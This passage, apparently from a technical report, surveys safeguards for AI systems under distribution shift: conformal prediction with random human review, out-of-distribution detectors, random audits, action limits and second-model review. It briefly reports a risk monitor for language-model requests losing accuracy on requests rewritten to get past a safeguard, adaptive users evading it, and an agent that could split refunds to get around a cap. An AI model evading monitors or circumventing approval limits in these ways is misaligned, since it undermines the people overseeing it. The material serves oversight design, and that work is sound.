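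Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study the harder case in which the system either returns a set or asks for the label, and gets no feedback on the sets it returns. Their method sends a small share ε of cases to a person at random, whatever the confidence score. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that case. The method divides these results by ε to make up for the cases without labels, and is more likely to choose thresholds with better estimated records.

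Over T cases, ε is 1 divided by the cube root of T. With |M| candidate thresholds, the guarantee is

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln |M|) + 1) ÷ T^(1/3),

where β is a level that the operator picks and queries count as misses. The table works this out for β = 0.90 and 32 thresholds.

| Cases | Sent to a person at random | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 464 | 68% |
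| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 85% |

Coverage in Skalse and colleagues' experiments was above the guaranteed level, often well above it, but an operator with a few thousand cases has little assurance in advance. They also prove that using features or past results to choose which cases to query can't improve the worst-case guarantee over choosing at random.

They tested the method on a monitor that sorts requests to a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The monitor, trained on plainly worded requests, was 79% accurate on those and 59% accurate on versions rewritten to get past a safeguard. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, the sets for the rewritten requests contained the right category 72% of the time and listed three categories on average. If a set includes both "safe" and a risk category, it doesn't determine whether to let the request through, so a person or a stronger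 model would have to decide.

Adaptive conformal inference, which used the label of every request, needed smaller sets for the same coverage. The difference was small, considering that the new method used only about 5% of the labels. The guarantee assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a user who sees which requests the monitor lets through and writes the next one accordingly.

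## Safeguards that do not rely on the confidence score

Conformal prediction still starts from the model's scores, so if the model gives nearly all its probability to a wrong answer, the prediction set can contain only that answer. Other safeguards do not use the score. An operator can screen out unfamiliar inputs, check a random sample of confident cases, restrict when the system may act, or have a second system review its answers.

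### Distance from the training data

A distance detector flags a case that lies far from the training cases. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for features that vary together:

D(x) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the vector of features for the new case, μ is the vector of their averages in the training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose heart rate and temperature have a correlation of 0.8 among a hospital's patients. A patient with both readings two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If the temperature is two standard deviations above average and the heart rate is two below, the distance is 6.3, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

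A detector that measures an input's distance from the training data would flag the extreme inputs for which Hein and colleagues proved that softmax confidence approaches 1. But many detectors measure distance between the network's internal representations, and the network may represent an unusual input much like its training data.

The operator also has to choose the detector's cutoff. If 95% of familiar cases pass, the other 5% are false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 cases are unfamiliar and the detector catches eight, a person receives those eight along with about 50 familiar ones.

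### Density models

A density model learns how common each kind of input was in the training data. Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system should refuse to answer when this density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a network that computes the density of an image exactly. They measured density in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

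| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | House numbers | 2.389 |

The unfamiliar images had the higher density in both tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value makes the density of a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that rejected low-density images would therefore reject familiar dogs and trucks before unfamiliar house numbers. Two other kinds of density model had the same fault. The fault did not appear when the datasets were swapped, since a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

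For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap partly to how much the pixel values vary. Suppose the training images follow a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, where each value has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then lie about 55 units from the center. Images with half that variation lie about 28 units away, where the density is higher even though almost no training image is that close to the center. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as most likely when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

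An operator could flag unusually high densities as well as low ones. That would catch many of these house numbers, but not new inputs whose density falls in the normal range.

### Whether detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) examines when a detector trained on familiar data can be expected to work on unfamiliar data. It treats a problem as learnable if enough training data make it very likely that the detector comes close to the best possible one, and it proves that this is impossible in several scenarios. One basic obstacle is overlap, because if some inputs from an unknown class look exactly like familiar ones, a detector can't flag them without flagging the familiar ones too.

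Fang also finds that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic", given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data is enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can differ between problems. In several cases where detection is not uniformly learnable, it is non-uniformly learnable. An operator may still not know how much data a particular problem needs.

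### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether uncertainty estimates can identify unfamiliar patients. They trained networks to predict from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient would die in the hospital. The data came from two datasets, one of 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and the other of 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. The uncertainty methods included plain softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and several ensembles. For comparison, they also used two simple models of the inputs. One was an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each record and flags those it reconstructs poorly.

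The first test multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most networks, altered records became harder to detect as the multiplier grew, even though more extreme values should be easier to spot. The AUROC for separating altered from unaltered records fell far below 0.5. An agent using these networks' estimates would have been most confident about the most corrupted records. The two models of the inputs did not have this problem.

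They then left groups of patients out of training, including epilepsy patients, planned admissions and emergency admissions, and tried to detect them afterwards. Every method, including the two models of the inputs, failed on all groups except newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. Detection of emergency admissions was barely better than guessing, even though the models predicted deaths less well in this group, with an AUROC of about 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for patients overall.

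Finally, the researchers treated one set of records as unfamiliar to networks trained on the other. The models of the inputs detected the change best. But the networks still predicted deaths well on the unfamiliar set, so a perfect detector would have escalated every new patient and prevented few errors. A detector only identifies unfamiliar inputs, and a network can still be right about those.

### Detectors for language models

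*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is blurry for a language model. An operator can instead define "familiar" by the job the model is supposed to do. The paper's detector uses a small additional model to track how the language model's internal activations change from layer to layer. It doesn't need examples of unfamiliar text or labels for the familiar text.

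*AP-OOD* (2026) gives a cooking recipe sent to a news summarizer as an example of out-of-distribution input. Its detector examines the representations of individual tokens instead of only a summary of the whole text. If half the tokens deviate from the usual pattern in one direction and half in the other, their average may look normal. The method improved detection in summarization and translation.

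The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports work by Liu and others in which language models detected unfamiliar inputs effectively without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on familiar data could improve detection further. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts such detectors to find invented claims in a model's reasoning. This is closer to what an operator wants to know, because the adapted detectors are meant to find bad answers rather than unfamiliar questions.

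None of these detectors would flag the shop's day-45 refund requests, because the requests themselves haven't changed.

### A detector before the deferral rule

On unfamiliar inputs, a learned deferral system's decisions about when to defer can be as unreliable as its answers. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) therefore add a detector that sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person before the deferral rule decides the rest.

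The table gives the total reward in the tests, after subtracting any penalty for asking. Rewards are comparable only within a row. In the simulations, one input averaged 1 (mild shift) or 9 (severe shift) in training and 0 in use. The digit tests used simulated people, while the sentences from biomedical articles had labels from real annotators.

| Test | Person only | Model only | Deferral rule | Detector and deferral rule |
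|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, mild shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Simulation, severe shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Biomedical sentences | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

Under the mild shift, the detector did slightly worse than the deferral rule alone, because the model could still handle many of the unfamiliar cases. The detector helped most in the last two rows, where it sent every case to a person. This was the right choice in the experiment, but in a real service it could cause a queue like the one that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

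The researchers also tuned the detector's cutoff on a small sample of outcomes, 150 cases in the test with biomedical sentences. An operator with 150 outcomes from the new conditions could see from them that the model was doing badly, but the detector can also sort later cases one by one.

### Random checks

Chatrath and colleagues warn that a threshold qualified on one population is not guaranteed to hold under arbitrary shift. They call for continuous monitoring but do not design it. The simplest design sends a person a fixed share, chosen at random, of the cases the agent is confident enough to handle alone. Because the score does not affect which of these cases are chosen, the errors in the sample are representative of the errors the agent makes alone.

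The bird app's accuracy at a score of 0.9 fell from 90% to 75%. Suppose an expert checks n randomly chosen photographs with this score, and the operator raises an alarm if at least k answers are wrong. The chance of an alarm is

Pr(alarm) = Σ C(n, j) × eʲ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where e is the error rate and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. With e = 0.10, this is the chance of a false alarm. With e = 0.25, it is the chance of noticing the fall.

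| Checks | Alarm at | False alarm | Fall noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 errors | 4% | 59% |
| 40 | 8 errors | 4% | 82% |
| 60 | 11 errors | 3% | 91% |

Twenty checks give an operator slightly better than even odds of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 75%, and 40 give a good chance. Measuring an accuracy of 75% to within five points takes far more checks, 288, because it requires more precision than telling 75% from 90%. An operator who repeats the test after every 40 new checks should expect a false alarm about once in 24 rounds.

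Checking a larger share of cases lets fewer errors through in the meantime. At 2%, it takes 2,000 confident photographs to collect 40 checks, and the app gives about 300 more wrong names than it would have before the shift. At 10%, it takes 400 photographs, and the app gives about 60 more wrong names. The number of photographs per day affects how long this takes, but not how many errors occur.

Small error rates are much harder to monitor. An operator needs about 550 checks for the same 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 99.8% to 99%, if four errors trigger the alarm. Random checks can also miss rare situations altogether. If one case in 1,000 is of a particular kind, an operator needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Random checks of Waymo's trips would therefore probably have missed the closed freeway lanes.

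Reviewer errors also increase the number of checks needed. Suppose the decision has two options, the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of the app's. The reviewer would disagree with the app in 18% of cases before the shift and 30% after it, compared with 10% and 25% for a reviewer who made no errors. The smaller gap roughly doubles the number of checks needed. Cases from one patient or customer also tend to be similar, so 40 checks on ten patients provide less information than 40 checks on 40 patients.

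### Limits on circumstances and actions

Operators can also bar the system in advance from acting in certain conditions. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo had weather restrictions in place while it was still developing the full remedy, according to the Los Angeles Times. Restrictions are quicker to introduce than better perception, because a car that stays off the road doesn't have to judge the water.

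How well the restriction works depends on its trigger, which came too late for the Atlanta storm. A more sensitive trigger, such as any forecast of heavy rain, would miss fewer floods but also take cars off many dry streets, which would inconvenience mainly passengers rather than reviewers.

A limit also works better if the system can apply it without recognizing the danger. A rule against entering construction zones fails when driving software misses the cones, but a rule against using freeways needs only a map, so it prevents errors even in freeway closures that the software doesn't recognize.

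Approval rules limit which actions an agent can take alone, regardless of the circumstances. Suppose the shop's agent may issue refunds of up to $50 by itself and handles at most 200 a day. Under any kind of shift, it can't lose more than $10,000 a day through wrong refunds, even if its confidence scores are useless and its policy is out of date. The cap doesn't cover wrong refusals, and an agent that could split a refund into several payments might get around the $50 limit unless the rule applied to the whole order. The list of actions that need approval also has to stay short enough that people keep reading the requests.

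### Independent review

A second model can review every answer, and a person can decide only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong. If they share five of those errors, they disagree on ten cases and agree on a wrong answer in five. If they share none, they disagree on 20 and never agree on a wrong answer.

Shift can increase the overlap between two models' errors. If both learned from the same daylight photographs, they may make the same mistakes at dusk. Suppose each now gets 25 decisions wrong and they share 20 of those errors. They still disagree on ten cases, so the reviewer's workload looks normal, but the number of wrong answers they agree on has risen from five to 20. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three coding agents usually made the same forecast before starting a task, and those shared forecasts were mostly wrong.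 Prompting a reviewing model to look for bugs doesn't make it independent.

Ulmer and colleagues' results suggest that adding a different method helps more than adding another copy of the same one. Ordinary ensembles failed to detect corrupted records, but the autoencoder detected them because it modeled the records instead of the outcome. An "anchored" ensemble, which pulls each member towards a different random set of weights, also did comparatively well, though its AUROC for predicting deaths in the Boston data was slightly lower than an ordinary ensemble's (0.837 against 0.847). Even these methods missed most of the unfamiliar patient groups, so different methods can still fail on the same cases.

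A reviewer can also use different information from the agent. A short script that reads the shop's current returns policy would catch a wrong refusal on day 45, while a second language model trained on old requests might repeat it. The script works only if someone updates the policy file when the rule changes. Automated tests are a similar check on a coding agent, as long as the agent didn't write them with the same misunderstanding it had when writing the code.

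### What each safeguard needs and costs

The next table assumes a detector that passes 95% of familiar cases, random checks on 2% of 1,000 confident cases, and the two models with overlapping errors. The last two columns show how many cases a person has to handle.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Shift it withstands | Per 1,000 ordinary cases | Per 1,000 cases after a severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
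| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Familiar cases, and ideally some outcomes to set the cutoff | New inputs that look different, but not changed answers to the same inputs | 50 | Up to 1,000 |
| Random checks | A reviewer who can recognize errors | Any shift that causes frequent errors, after a delay | 20 | 20 until the alarm |
| Limits on circumstances | A reliable trigger, such as a map or weather alert | Conditions that someone listed in advance | None inside the limits | All excluded cases, unless the service stops |
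| Approval for listed actions | A list of costly actions and an attentive approver | Any shift, for those actions only | Every listed action | Every listed action |
| Second model or method | Different training data, information or technique | Shifts that don't mislead both in the same way | 100 | 100 in the example, despite more errors |
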